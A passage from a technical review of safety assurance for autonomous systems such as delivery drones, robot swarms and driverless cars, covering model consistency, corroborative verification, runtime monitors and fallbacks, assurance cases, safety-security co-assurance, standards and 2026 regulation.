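They illustrate this with objects made of small cubes, seen from above and from the side. Each cube has coordinates $(x, y, z)$. The top view shows $x$ and $y$, and the side view shows $y$ and $z$. If the top view contains only $(1, 1)$ and the side view only $(2, 2)$, the views are inconsistent, because every cube has $y = 1$ in the top view and $y = 2$ in the side view.

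One view can also correct another. Suppose the views may contain squares that the object does not fill. If the top view contains $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$ and the side view contains $(1,2)$ and $(2,2)$, only $y = 1$ appears in both, so an engineer can delete $(3,3)$ from the top view and $(2,2)$ from the side view.

Consistent views may still fail to identify the object. Two different drones could match all five of a team's views, just as a solid cube and a hollow one look the same from every side. The definition can also be too lenient, because if every view is allowed to show more than the system contains, an empty system is a witness for any set of views.

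For systems with finitely many states, Reineke and Tripakis give a method for testing exact consistency. It builds the largest system that all the views allow, then checks whether this system produces each view exactly. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with polynomial memory, but every known method may take exponential time.

This approach would detect the drone's outdated control model if both views stated the delay, since a sensor's readings cannot always be both 0.05 and 0.5 seconds old. If the control view left the delay out, the check could find a witness that flies smoothly with delayed readings. Such a drone is physically impossible, but the check cannot rule it out unless someone adds the equation that links delay to swinging.

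Reineke and Tripakis left algorithms for views of different kinds to future work. A later journal version by Reineke, Stergiou and Tripakis, with the same title, extends the framework to several kinds of discrete system. Their work provides algorithms for a narrow class of models, while the categorical theories cover many more kinds of model but have fewer working checks.

### Progress up to late 2026

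Most of the theory's recent progress concerns maps between systems. Libkind and Myers point out that earlier categorical theories often described how systems join but not how a detailed model relates to a simpler one. Their framework describes both, and its maps can change a system's interface. This matters because a control model and an architecture model of the same sensor rarely have the same inputs and outputs. The framework covers Moore machines, differential equations, decision processes with random outcomes, and Petri nets, which are diagrams of events and the resources they use.

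Available software includes AlgebraicJulia, a family of open-source Julia packages for building scientific models from parts. One of these packages, AlgebraicDynamics, was a starting point for Bakirtzis and Topcu's proposal. CatColab, from the Topos Institute, is an environment where people can build formal models together.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has made the largest commitment. It funded both Libkind and Myers's paper and Capucci and Myers's, and its *Safeguarded AI* programme also lists Myers's "Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI" among its projects. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's director, Ammann, described a plan for a common mathematical language in which engineers could combine models of software, physics, chance and neural networks. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis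 of most databases, and calls the choice of categorical foundations a bet. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools of this kind.

Ammann expects AI agents to use the new language more than people do. This could remove one obstacle to the categorical approach, which is that few engineers know the mathematics. An agent could draw the diagrams, propose maps between views and try to prove that the maps preserve what they should. People would still have to examine the specifications and assumptions.

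There is still little industrial evidence that category theory can connect model views. The ARIA programme runs until the end of 2027 and has chosen cybersecurity as its first application, with vehicles and other physical systems to follow as the tools mature. Ammann's example of formal proof on a real aircraft is HACMS, an American project in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks on systems that included a helicopter. HACMS shows the value of proving components correct, but it is not evidence for connecting model views through category theory. A fairer test would give engineers a real design with known inconsistencies between its views and compare how many they find using a categorical tool, a simpler consistency checker and an ordinary design review.

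## How can proof, simulation, trials and monitoring be combined?

Engineers can also find gaps between models by checking the same requirement in several ways and investigating any differences in the results. This is especially helpful for a swarm, a group of simple robots that produce useful behaviour only as a group. No robot's program contains a plan for the whole job, so engineers cannot tell from one program whether the group will work safely.

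### A cloakroom run by robots

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts a machine-learning assurance process to swarms. Its example is a public cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 guests, where robots collect, store and return jackets. Existing robot standards cover individual machines but not hazards that the group creates, such as several robots together blocking an escape route.

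The process has six stages, and engineers can return to an earlier one when they find a problem:

1. Scoping: they describe the room, the robots' sensors and radio, the group's task and the hazards.
2. Requirements: they turn the hazards into measurable limits for the whole swarm, with and without faults.
3. Data: they decide which conditions the tests must cover and what each robot may know. In the cloakroom, a robot can exchange data only with robots within 5 metres.
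4. Designing the behaviour: they choose rules for the individual robots, by hand or by automatic search, and test whether the desired group behaviour results.
5. Verification: they match each requirement to a suitable method. A faulty wheel is easier to simulate than to model formally, while a probabilistic model suits the time robots spend standing still.
6. Deployment: they list expected differences between the tests and real use, then try the swarm in a controlled area where they can shut all of it down.

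Each stage also produces part of the assurance case. The second stage gives the cloakroom limits such as these:

| Concern | Limit |
|---|---|
| Collisions above 0.5 metres per second | Fewer than one a day without faults, fewer than two with faults |
| Robots standing still | Fewer than 10% of the swarm outside the delivery site at any time, counting a robot as stationary after 10 seconds |
| Speed near people | Below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest |
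| Requests for help | Fewer than five robots asking a trained worker at the same time |

The last limit is the kind that Waymo's fleet lacked when hundreds of its cars met dark traffic lights in San Francisco. Other limits are harder to apply. In a swarm of five, one stationary robot is 20 percent of the swarm, so the 10 percent limit means no robot may stand still for more than 10 seconds. Another requirement allows serious collisions to rise by less than 0.1 percent when a tenth of the robots lose communication. If the swarm normally has one such collision every two days, that is less than one extra collision in 2,000 days, which no practical test could detect.

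A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the team checked all but one in a simulated copy of a laboratory measuring 4 by 4 metres. The unchecked requirement was that the swarm operate only where people carry devices that send their location to the robots. The team reports no measurements from these simulations, and simulating such a small room gives little evidence about how the swarm would behave at an event with thousands of guests. The team left a complete worked example for later.

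### Three answers to one question

The verification stage can use a method, later called corroborative verification, that Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) developed for a different task in *An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. Engineers check the same requirement with a formal model, a simulation and a physical trial. A formal model can cover every case it describes but leaves out most of the physics, whereas a trial includes the physics but covers few cases. If the results disagree, at least one model, requirement or tool is wrong, and the engineers look for the error.

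Webster and colleagues applied it to BERT 2, a humanoid robot that hands an object to a person. The robot should let go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the object, holding it and pulling on it. The team wanted to know whether at least 95 percent of handovers would succeed, as a factory might require, or at least 60 percent, which would be enough for research. The first formal model gave a success rate of almost 100 percent, but only 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded. In trials with ten volunteers, 88 of 100 handovers succeeded.

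The disagreements led to several corrections:

- The simulated robot dropped the object in 20 percent of runs, which the formal model had not considered possible. The real robot dropped it in 3 of 100 separate tests, so the team made the simulated physics more realistic.
- The formal model let each sensor try again until it gave the right answer. The team had measured failures per handover, so they changed the model to allow one reading per sensor.
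- In one of 500 new simulations, the robot's program crashed because its motion planner did not respond in time. The volunteers' trials had not revealed this fault, and the team added it to the formal model.

After these changes, the simulation gave 87.8 percent and the formal model 88.0 percent. This close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In effect, the final formal model multiplies the success rates for pressure sensing, location sensing, grip and motion planning:

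$$0.929 \times 0.969 \times 0.98 \times 0.998 \approx 0.880.$$

The first three rates come from the volunteers' trials and the fourth from the simulation. The team had adjusted the simulated person's pull by trial and error until the simulation's failure rate matched the trials. The match shows that the models can reproduce the trials, but only new trials under different conditions could show that they can predict outcomes. The errors the team found in the process are a more convincing result than the match.

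A second requirement, that the robot must hand over the object if the person is ready, shows how a definition can hide a failure. The robot broke this rule in 10 of 98 trials but in none of 446 simulated cases. The simulation counted a person as ready only if the sensors indicated it, so it could not register a sensor error as a violation.

Few researchers combine even two kinds of proof. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers and found that 31 (17 percent) used more than one kind of formal method, up from 13 percent in an earlier survey.

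### The swarm and the fire exit

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applied corroborative verification to a small version of the cloakroom. Five robots wandered at random round an arena 3.7 metres square, looked for three carriers, lifted them and took them to a deposit area. No robot was allowed in a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one in an amber zone around it. The limit on stationary robots also applied.

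The team used four kinds of evidence:

- A simple simulation, run 1,000 times for 200 simulated seconds each, in which robots recognised objects perfectly and carriers vanished on delivery.
- A detailed simulation with realistic physics, run 10 times, using the same control code as the real robots.
- Formal models for the probabilistic model checker PRISM, which the team built from the data of both simulations. They describe the swarm by the share of robots searching, picking up, dropping off or avoiding something, and the team checked about 55 properties.
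- Five trials with real robots, which overhead cameras tracked. These tested only the fire exit rule.

All four showed robots breaking the fire exit rule. In the formal model built from the simple simulation, the first violation came at step 11 of 200, about 11 seconds into the run. The methods disagreed about how long the violations lasted:

| Average time in a 200-second run | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
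|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

The simulation underestimated the crowding near the exit by a factor of four. The team attributes such differences to random movement and small inaccuracies that build up over a run. It says that running enough physical trials to test this explanation would cost too much. The cameras also lost track of robots at times, once for 22.8 seconds, and the team filled each gap with the nearest known position.

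The violation itself is not very surprising. The red zone covers about 11 percent of the floor. If five robots wandered evenly and independently over the arena, at least one would be in the zone

$$1 - (1 - 0.115)^5 \approx 46\%$$

of the time, or about 91 seconds per run. Nothing in the robots' rules told them to stay away from the exit, so much of the problem was a requirement that nobody had passed down from the swarm to its members.

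In the simple simulation, robots spent more time avoiding things than working, and the team warns that they could keep dodging one another indefinitely. The simulation also violated the limit on stationary robots.

After feedback from the verification engineers, the designers gave the simple simulation a separate state for dropping off a carrier. The team reports no other change. The remedies for the swarm were still proposals: a radio beacon to keep robots away from the exit, better spacing, and random time limits on avoidance. The study therefore shows that the methods can find a problem, but not that they led to a safer swarm.

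### How much does agreement count?

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share assumptions. One wrong assumption can make all of them miss the same fault, just as one clock error can disable two safety barriers. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore advises considering common causes of failure and the conditions under which each result is valid before pooling evidence.

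The swarm study's formal models depended heavily on its simulations. In the model built from the detailed simulation, a robot was in the red zone for 46 of 200 one-second steps, which matches the 46 seconds obtained directly from the simulation. PRISM made it easier to ask further questions about the data but did not provide a second measurement. The real robots and the detailed simulation shared their control code, so a mistake in that code would affect both. All the methods also assumed the same small arena with no guests.

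These shared assumptions hardly matter for the fire exit, because robots entered the red zone in a trial, and one such trial is enough to show that they can break the rule. The assumptions would matter much more if the robots had obeyed the rule under every method. A crowd that pushed the robots towards the exit could then cause a violation that none of the methods covered.

### A monitor and a trusted fallback

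Even good checks before release cannot cover every flight, and showing very low failure rates by testing would take far too long, so engineers can add runtime assurance, which checks the system while it operates. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turning F-16. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

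In a common design called Simplex, a main controller flies the drone, a monitor watches its state, and a simpler fallback controller takes over when a switching rule requires it. Engineers need to verify the monitor, the fallback and the switching rule. They do not have to verify the main controller to the same standard, so it can be a neural network, and they can replace it without verifying the other parts again. The guarantee still depends on an accurate model of the drone. Hobbs and colleagues recommend having some confidence in the main controller, since the fallback is not a substitute for it.

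The switching rule must act before the danger becomes unavoidable. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not crashed yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The basic condition is

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{recover}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

Suppose a drone flies at speed $v$ towards a wall that its sensor first detects 20 metres away. If it does nothing, it hits the wall after $t_{\text{harm}} = 20/v$ seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs $v^2/8$ metres to stop. At its original speed it would cover that distance in $t_{\text{recover}} = v/8$ seconds, so it must start braking at least that long before the expected impact.

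With a laser sensor, readings are 0.05 seconds old. The monitor waits 0.4 seconds for further readings to rule out a false alarm, and switching takes 0.1, so $t_{\text{detect}} = 0.55$ seconds. With a camera whose readings are half a second old, it is 1 second. (All these figures are invented.)

| Speed in metres per second | Time to harm | Detect and recover, laser | Detect and recover, camera |
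|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.50 seconds | 1.55 seconds | 2.00 seconds |
| 10 | 2.00 seconds | 1.80 seconds | 2.25 seconds |
| 12 | 1.67 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 2.50 seconds |

At 10 metres per second, a drone with the laser has enough time to stop, but one with the camera would hit the wall at about 4.5 metres per second, even though its main controller, monitor and fallback all work as designed. If a team replaces the laser without recalculating the switching rule, the safeguard relies on the same outdated assumption as the height control did. Uber's one-second pause before emergency braking similarly reduced the time available to stop.

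It is also hard to work out which states the fallback can recover from. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as the main constraint on a switching rule. A cautious estimate of these states makes the drone switch unnecessarily, while an optimistic one makes it switch too late. For a system with several parts, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each part's switching rule from assume-guarantee contracts, so engineers do not have to analyse one very large combined model.

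### What the monitor can perceive

A monitor is easiest to trust if it does not depend on learned perception. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. Conventional navigation and guidance can check whether the drone is inside and bring it back if it is not.

Avoiding pedestrians is harder, because if the main system misses a pedestrian, a monitor that uses the same picture of the street will approve a path through that person. Separate sensors and software help, but some scenes are difficult for every system, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can feasibly validate that two perception systems fail independently.

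One proposal uses several layers. A second AI system with its own perception intervenes early and gently, and a simple, conventionally verified system brakes as a last resort. The AI layer needs only modest assurance because its job is to make emergency braking rare. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also aims to avoid needless interventions, by letting the learned and verified parts of perception cooperate. Engineers then also have to check the connection between these parts, because an error in the learned part must not disable the verified one.

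### When the fallback creates a new danger

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that monitors and fallbacks can introduce hazards. In one of their examples, a car's main system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, while the emergency system detects an unknown obstacle and brakes hard. A driver close behind may not be able to stop. A Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian during a pull-over manoeuvre that was also meant to reduce risk.

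Two fallbacks can also combine badly, even if each makes sense for the danger it was designed for. Suppose a drone brakes and hovers when something blocks its path, and lands at once when its battery runs low. If a crane blocks its path and doesn't move, the drone hovers until its battery is low and then lands on the street below.

Switching back can be dangerous too. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return control as soon as the state is safe, from latched ones, which wait for a release condition. The two stable controllers that fail when they alternate illustrate the danger. Suppose A is the main controller, B is the fallback, and A runs for only one step between interventions. If B runs for five steps each time, some errors grow by 28 percent in every six-step cycle, but if B runs for six steps, they shrink. Engineers therefore have to verify the whole switching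 pattern, because a proof that the fallback is stable does not cover it.

### Keeping the assurance case up to date

A monitor can also supply evidence for the assurance case after release. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a framework for an inspection robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. It has three phases:

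- Before release, formal verification supports the claims in the assurance case.
- During operation, monitors check the assumptions behind those claims. A claim reopens if an assumption fails or if confidence in it drops below a set level, such as 0.95.
- After a change, engineers work out which claims it affects and renew their evidence, taking account of risk and cost.

The team carried out only the first phase, on a model of an illustrative mission. They modelled the robot in RoboChart, a notation for robot software, and checked the robot's logic with the model checker FDR4. For example, they verified that its safety controller, which has 209 states in the model, can never get stuck. They used PRISM to assess probabilities, such as how likely the robot is to enter a forbidden area or run its battery too low.

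The PRISM2GSN software connects the PRISM results to the assurance case. Whenever an engineer saves a changed list of properties, the software runs PRISM again and rewrites the part of the argument that depends on the results. Engineers still have to link the FDR4 results and add the markers for future monitoring by hand. The work shows that software can keep an argument consistent with a formal model, but it provides no evidence from a robot in operation.

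People also have to check that a formula matches the claim it is used to support. The team describes one PRISM property as guaranteeing that a radiation warning always puts the robot into its slower caution mode, but the formula only requires the robot to be in caution mode during a warning at least once. A robot that ignored its first warning and obeyed the second would satisfy it. Using two methods helps here because a separate FDR4 check is stricter, tying each radiation reading to the correct speed.

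The robot's fallback at critical radiation levels is to stop where it is, ignore its operator and wait to be retrieved. The paper's discussion describes this mode as triggering "immediate withdrawal", but the robot in the model does not withdraw. PRISM can check that the robot always stops, but validation is needed to decide whether it should stop where a person may have to go and fetch it.

Other researchers are working on the later phases. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, update confidence in a program that detects traffic cones. They divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After $r$ favourable and $s$ unfavourable observations, these are

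$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

In tests before release, the program found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The team then increased the uncertainty because the test pictures might not be representative. In operation, a monitor checks whether the program misses too large a share of nearby cones in each camera frame. Confidence rises gradually during periods without a violation and drops immediately when one occurs. The team deliberately made this method more cautious than the standard rule for updating probabilities.

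Herd and colleagues demonstrated the method in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. On a real road, identifying the cones a car failed to detect would require another sensor or a later review. The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, but when a car passes the same row of cones in the same light, each new frame adds little information.

Monitoring can give useful warnings even without a formula for confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest recording how often a driverless car comes within a metre of a pedestrian. If one car does so unusually often, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, the design or its assurance case may be wrong, and engineers can find this out before anyone is hurt.

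*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends linking every safety claim to its evidence and the assumptions that make the evidence valid. For the delivery drone, the claim that height control is stable would depend on the assumption that readings are at most 0.05 seconds old. A monitor could compare each reading's age with this limit. In a test before the first delivery, it would detect that readings exceed the limit with the new camera, and the claim would have to be reassessed.

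Doing this for a large system is difficult. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists three obstacles: too much operational data, the computing needed to revise arguments automatically, and the lack of common standards. Engineers also have to know which assumptions to monitor. Monitoring sensor delays would have revealed the fault in the swinging drone, but it would not have helped with the drone that landed on a road, where nobody had written down that the ground below had to be clear.

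## What must be shown before such a system is certified?

An authority that certifies a delivery drone has to decide before the drone has a long service record. The company submits proofs, simulations, test results and monitoring plans, along with an assurance case arguing that together they are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes such arguments as "defensible". An assessor should therefore try to refute the argument before accepting it.

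### Claims, evidence and objections

Safety engineers usually follow a scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, according to Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud's *Security-Informed Safety* (2013). Here it is for an invented claim about the drone:

- **Claim:** the drone lands safely whenever its battery falls to 20 percent.
- **Evidence:** it did so in 200 test flights.
- **Argument:** the tests covered the winds, temperatures and loads that the company expects in service, so they are a fair sample of real flights.

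An objection can target any of these. If the drone crashes on the next test flight, the claim is false. If someone finds that all 200 flights used new batteries, the claim may still be true, but the argument no longer supports it. Engineers call such objections defeaters, and some now record them in the assurance case along with the responses to them.

An attack can invalidate a safety claim. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, gives the example of a driverless car whose safety case includes the claim that every identified hazard has a countermeasure. That claim would fail if an attacker got past the signature check on software updates and changed the threshold at which the car recognises objects. Zhao is concerned that Chinese engineers use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A reviewer who reads about an "*anquan* problem" may recheck the hazard analysis without considering attackers.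 English has separate words, but safety and security teams can still miss the possibility of such an attack if each reviews only its own claims.

Engineers divide a large claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. Haugen (2025), in *Building Confidence*, observes that they often stop when they can show compliance with an international standard, as if compliance needed no further justification. Stopping there is reasonable if the standard reflects long experience. There may be no such experience with new AI systems, so Haugen argues that engineers may have to justify the standard's methods too.

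### A short case for the drone

Suppose the company claims that the drone's parts do not interact dangerously. An assessor needs a more exact version, such as: "On daytime deliveries in the mapped suburb, no interaction between the drone's parts makes it hit people, traffic or buildings." The company could divide this into four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The team has listed every interaction that could matter | An STPA analysis, an inventory of shared processors, clocks, power and heat, and accident reports on similar drones | The team can list only what somebody thought of |
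| 2. Every interaction on the list is harmless or under control | Contract checks, proofs, and tests with late readings and lost links | A control can create a new interaction, as dropping the radio link did |
| 3. The models behind claim 2 match the real drone | Measurements of sensor delay and temperature on finished drones | The team measured a few drones in mild weather |
| 4. Claims 1 to 3 stay true in service | Reviews of every change, runtime monitors and incident reports | A monitor checks only the assumptions that somebody wrote down |

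The main claim follows from these claims because a dangerous interaction would have to be missing from the list, uncontrolled, wrongly modelled or new, and each claim rules out one of those possibilities.

Claim 1 is the weakest of the four. The team whose drone landed on a road because its clock was fast could have had excellent evidence for the other three claims and still missed the interaction, because it was never on the team's list. Better proofs of those three claims would not have reduced the doubt about Claim 1.

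Some invented numbers show how much claim 1 can matter. Suppose the assessor's doubt is 10 percent for claim 1, and 2, 3 and 5 percent for the others. Whether or not these doubts are related, the probability that all four claims are true is at least

$$1 - (0.10 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05) = 0.80.$$

Removing all doubt about claim 2 would raise this only to 82 percent, while halving the doubt about claim 1 would raise it to 85 percent. (These figures measure confidence in the argument. The risk of an accident may be much lower, because an interaction that the team missed could be rare or harmless.)

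Claim 1 is also hard to support because it is a claim that nothing is missing. Haugen points out that sometimes the only way to justify a claim is to find strong reasons to reject its opposite. For the drone, this means searching hard for a missing interaction and failing to find one. That failure is good evidence only if the search would probably have found a missing interaction had there been one.

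The company could test this by planting known interactions in a copy of the design. If independent reviewers find 16 out of 20 planted interactions, their success rate is 80 percent. If they also find 12 real ones, the total number of real interactions is probably about $12/0.8 = 15$, which suggests that three are still missing. The actual total is likely to be higher, because somebody had to think of the planted interactions, so they may be easier to find than the real ones.

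### One safety case that includes attacks

The drone's case also has to cover attackers, and Bloomfield and colleagues propose adding them to the existing safety case. They start with a skeleton case for a device such as a medical infusion pump, then go through it claim by claim and ask what security changes:

| Claim in the safety case | What security adds |
|---|---|
| The device delivers its service | A description of likely attackers and their resources, and a claim that the system does not leak information that would help them |
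| It will still do so in the future | Attackers get better and protections weaken, which may shorten the equipment's useful life |
| The delivered device matches the one that the assessors examined | Somebody may have tampered with it in the supply chain |
| It has the required safety properties | Security measures may conflict with reliability and availability |
| The makers have dealt with hazards and weaknesses | A development tool may insert malicious code or deliberately hide its findings |

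The hazards stay the same, but the engineers may have to change their judgment of how likely a hazard is to cause an accident. They also have to reconsider whether safety barriers are independent.

This review could have exposed the drone's clock problem. Dropping the link after a failed authentication is a security measure, so a reviewer using the fourth row would ask how it affects availability. It makes the link less available, and the safety team's rule requires the drone to land immediately when the link is lost. The reviewer would then have two of the three facts needed to predict the accident, but would still have to ask what might be below the drone.

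An attacker can also misuse a safety measure. In an example from the University of York, an attacker could use false data to make a vehicle apply its emergency brake in the middle of a road junction, where stopping may be dangerous. A single safety case helps because it covers the brake, the hazard and the attack in one argument.

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the method with a simplified case and do not compare it with another method. They expect some difficult compromises between safety and security, and warn that it will be hard to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable, a common legal test for safety in Britain.

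### Two processes with set meeting points

Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, argue against merging the two processes. They give several practical reasons:

- Safety engineers value openness, while security engineers sometimes have to keep information secret. A detailed safety case can show an attacker where a system is weak.
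- Security teams are often small, so their members cannot attend every joint meeting.
- Several major security patches may arrive in less time than a joint analysis takes.
- Engineers from one field may be overconfident about the other.

Complete separation does not work either, because the teams then discover conflicts late, when changes cost more. Johnson and Kelly therefore let each team keep its own methods and pace but set points at which the teams must exchange information. Both teams organise their arguments around the same principles. They define requirements, preserve their intent when breaking them down, satisfy them, and deal with any hazards or vulnerabilities that the software introduces. The confidence they need depends on how much the software contributes to the risk.

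The teams also record links between their results. If the security team changes an entry about a vulnerability, the safety team has to update every hazard linked to it. Suppose the drone's security team lowers the age limit for accepting messages from 30 seconds to 5. If the drone's clock is 10 seconds fast, new messages will look 10 seconds old, and the drone will reject messages it used to accept. If somebody has linked the rule to the hazard "the drone descends onto people or traffic", the safety team learns of the change before release.

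But somebody has to create that link first. Johnson and Kelly's framework is good at keeping known links up to date, but much less helpful for finding links that neither team has noticed. Bloomfield and colleagues' review is more likely to find a new link because one reviewer examines every safety claim with attacks in mind, but it takes more effort to repeat after each patch.

A company can use both approaches. Johnson and Kelly's two processes still have to produce one integrated assurance case, and a security-informed review is a sensible way to write its first version. Fixed meeting points can then keep the case current. This suits a large manufacturer with many suppliers, while a drone company with ten engineers may find it easier to put everyone in one room.

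There is little evidence about how well either approach works. Johnson and Kelly's paper proposes a framework but reports no trial of it. The Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network for safety engineers, has since based guidance for a joint case on that framework in *Security Informed Safety* (2025). British government guidance, *Managing tensions between security, safety and human factors requirements analyses* (2025), reported that there were still no worked examples of integrating safety and human factors with its approach to secure design. Johnson's later doctoral research also found organisational barriers, including unclear responsibilities and weak processes for deciding which risks to accept.

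### What the standards cover

Engineers can look to published standards for much of the content of an assurance case. Most of these standards deal with one cause of harm:

| Sector | Failures | Unintended behaviour without a failure | Attacks | Reconciling the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/SAE 21434 | ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600, for automated driving |
| Civil aircraft | ARP4754B | ARP4754B for mistakes in requirements, and EASA's AI guidance for learned parts | DO-326A | DO-326A, in part, by linking security to the safety assessment |
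| Industrial plant | IEC 61508 | No direct counterpart of ISO 21448 | IEC 62443 | IEC TR 63069, as advice |

The car industry has the clearest division of standards by source of harm. According to Zhao, ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a fault, because a function is inadequate, reaches the limits of its performance or is misused in a foreseeable way. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cyberattacks throughout the car's life. The incident in which a Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath falls mainly under ISO 21448, since investigators found no failure that could have contributed.

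The clock problem is harder to assign to a single standard. If a driverless car had the same rules as the drone, the wrong clock would be a fault under ISO 26262. Dropping the link would be a security measure under ISO/SAE 21434. Stopping in a dangerous place, as designed, would come under ISO 21448. An engineer could follow each standard within its own scope and still not examine the whole chain of events. ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain communication between their safety and security specialists, and ISO/SAE 21434 has a similar requirement, but the specialists still have to work out which questions to ask each other.

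ISO/TS 5083 brings the three concerns together for automated driving. UL 4600, to which Koopman was a main contributor, calls for a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It gives developers long lists of things to consider but does not set a level of performance that every vehicle must reach.

Aviation has a longer tradition of assessing the complete aircraft. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems, including checks that the requirements are correct and complete, so it addresses some behaviour that occurs when no part has failed. DO-326A adds a security process that considers the effects identified in the safety assessment. The machine learning guidance that EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published in 2024 covers systems that assist people or work with them. It leaves more independent systems for later, so it probably doesn't cover a drone that plans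 its own deliveries.

IEC TR 63069 addresses the conflict between safety and security in industrial plant, and advises engineers to make sure that neither kind of measure undermines the other. Because it is a technical report, it contains guidance, not requirements. It also does not supply a method for finding every conflict.

### Objectives written for autonomous systems

The SCSC has also written guidance specifically about autonomy. SCSC (2022), in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, divides the work into three levels:

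| Level | Main concern | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Preventing faults in software and computing hardware | The program that recognises roads |
| Autonomy architecture | Tolerating faults when computations join a larger system | A check on the route planner's output |
| Platform | What the complete machine should and should not do | Where the drone may land |

One platform-level objective requires developers to define acceptably safe behaviour for the whole machine. This would have helped the drone's engineers, who had never defined where it could land after losing its link. Another group of platform objectives concerns "interacting items". At the architecture level, the system has to tolerate inputs inconsistent with those used in training.

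SCSC describes the objectives as better supported by theory than by practice. Several projects had used them by 2022, but SCSC did not yet consider them "proven through use". A platform is typically a single vehicle, so the company has to extend the analysis to cover a fleet. Objectives for one robotaxi could leave out the backlog that formed when hundreds of Waymo's cars sent requests for help during a power cut.

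### What the law requires in December 2026

New international rules for driverless cars require a safety argument about the whole system. A UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must have audited safety management covering the system's whole life, and must show that their simulations and other test environments are credible (UN News, 2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as central to the framework.

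The UN forum also worked on a parallel global technical regulation. Under the proposal, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer has to test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and document a safety case for the entire driving task. After release, it has to monitor the vehicles and report on them.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted the texts said at a meeting in March that the texts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The advantage for finding dangerous interactions is that a safety case has to address the manufacturer's own design, whereas a fixed set of tests covers only interactions that its writers expected in every manufacturer's car. The disadvantage is that the result depends more on the assessor. An assessor who does not ask how a security measure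 affects a fallback may approve a case that leaves the question out.

National and EU laws are at different stages:

- **Britain's Automated Vehicles Act** became law in 2024. It sets the aim that self-driving cars be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The full scheme for authorising cars is not yet in operation, and the government's 2025 timetable was to introduce it in the second half of 2027.
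- **The EU's Machinery Regulation** applies from January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard, as well as faults. It would cover the robots in the cloakroom example but excludes aircraft and most road vehicles.
- **The EU's AI Act** includes duties on risk management, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed these until at least December 2027. For cars and drones, they will mostly take effect through the rules for those sectors.

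The British aim and the UN safety case both concern the behaviour of the complete vehicle, so a manufacturer cannot excuse a dangerous interaction by showing that every part met its own standard. The Machinery Regulation is narrower, but it usefully treats faults and attacks as possible causes of the same hazard.

The FAA's rule for flights like the delivery drone's is still pending.

### How often do developers certify autonomous parts?

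Many autonomous systems have been developed without certification. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 129 people from several industries. Among the 41 who answered the question about certification, 24 percent said their system had gone through a certification process. They reported that 26 percent of autonomous components were part of a certified system.

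These shares come from about ten projects. Respondents named NASA standards, a security configuration guide and internal company standards as the basis for certification, so some of them probably did not mean official recognition by a regulator. However, a research prototype may not need a certificate, and the figures do not show how many of the systems needed one.

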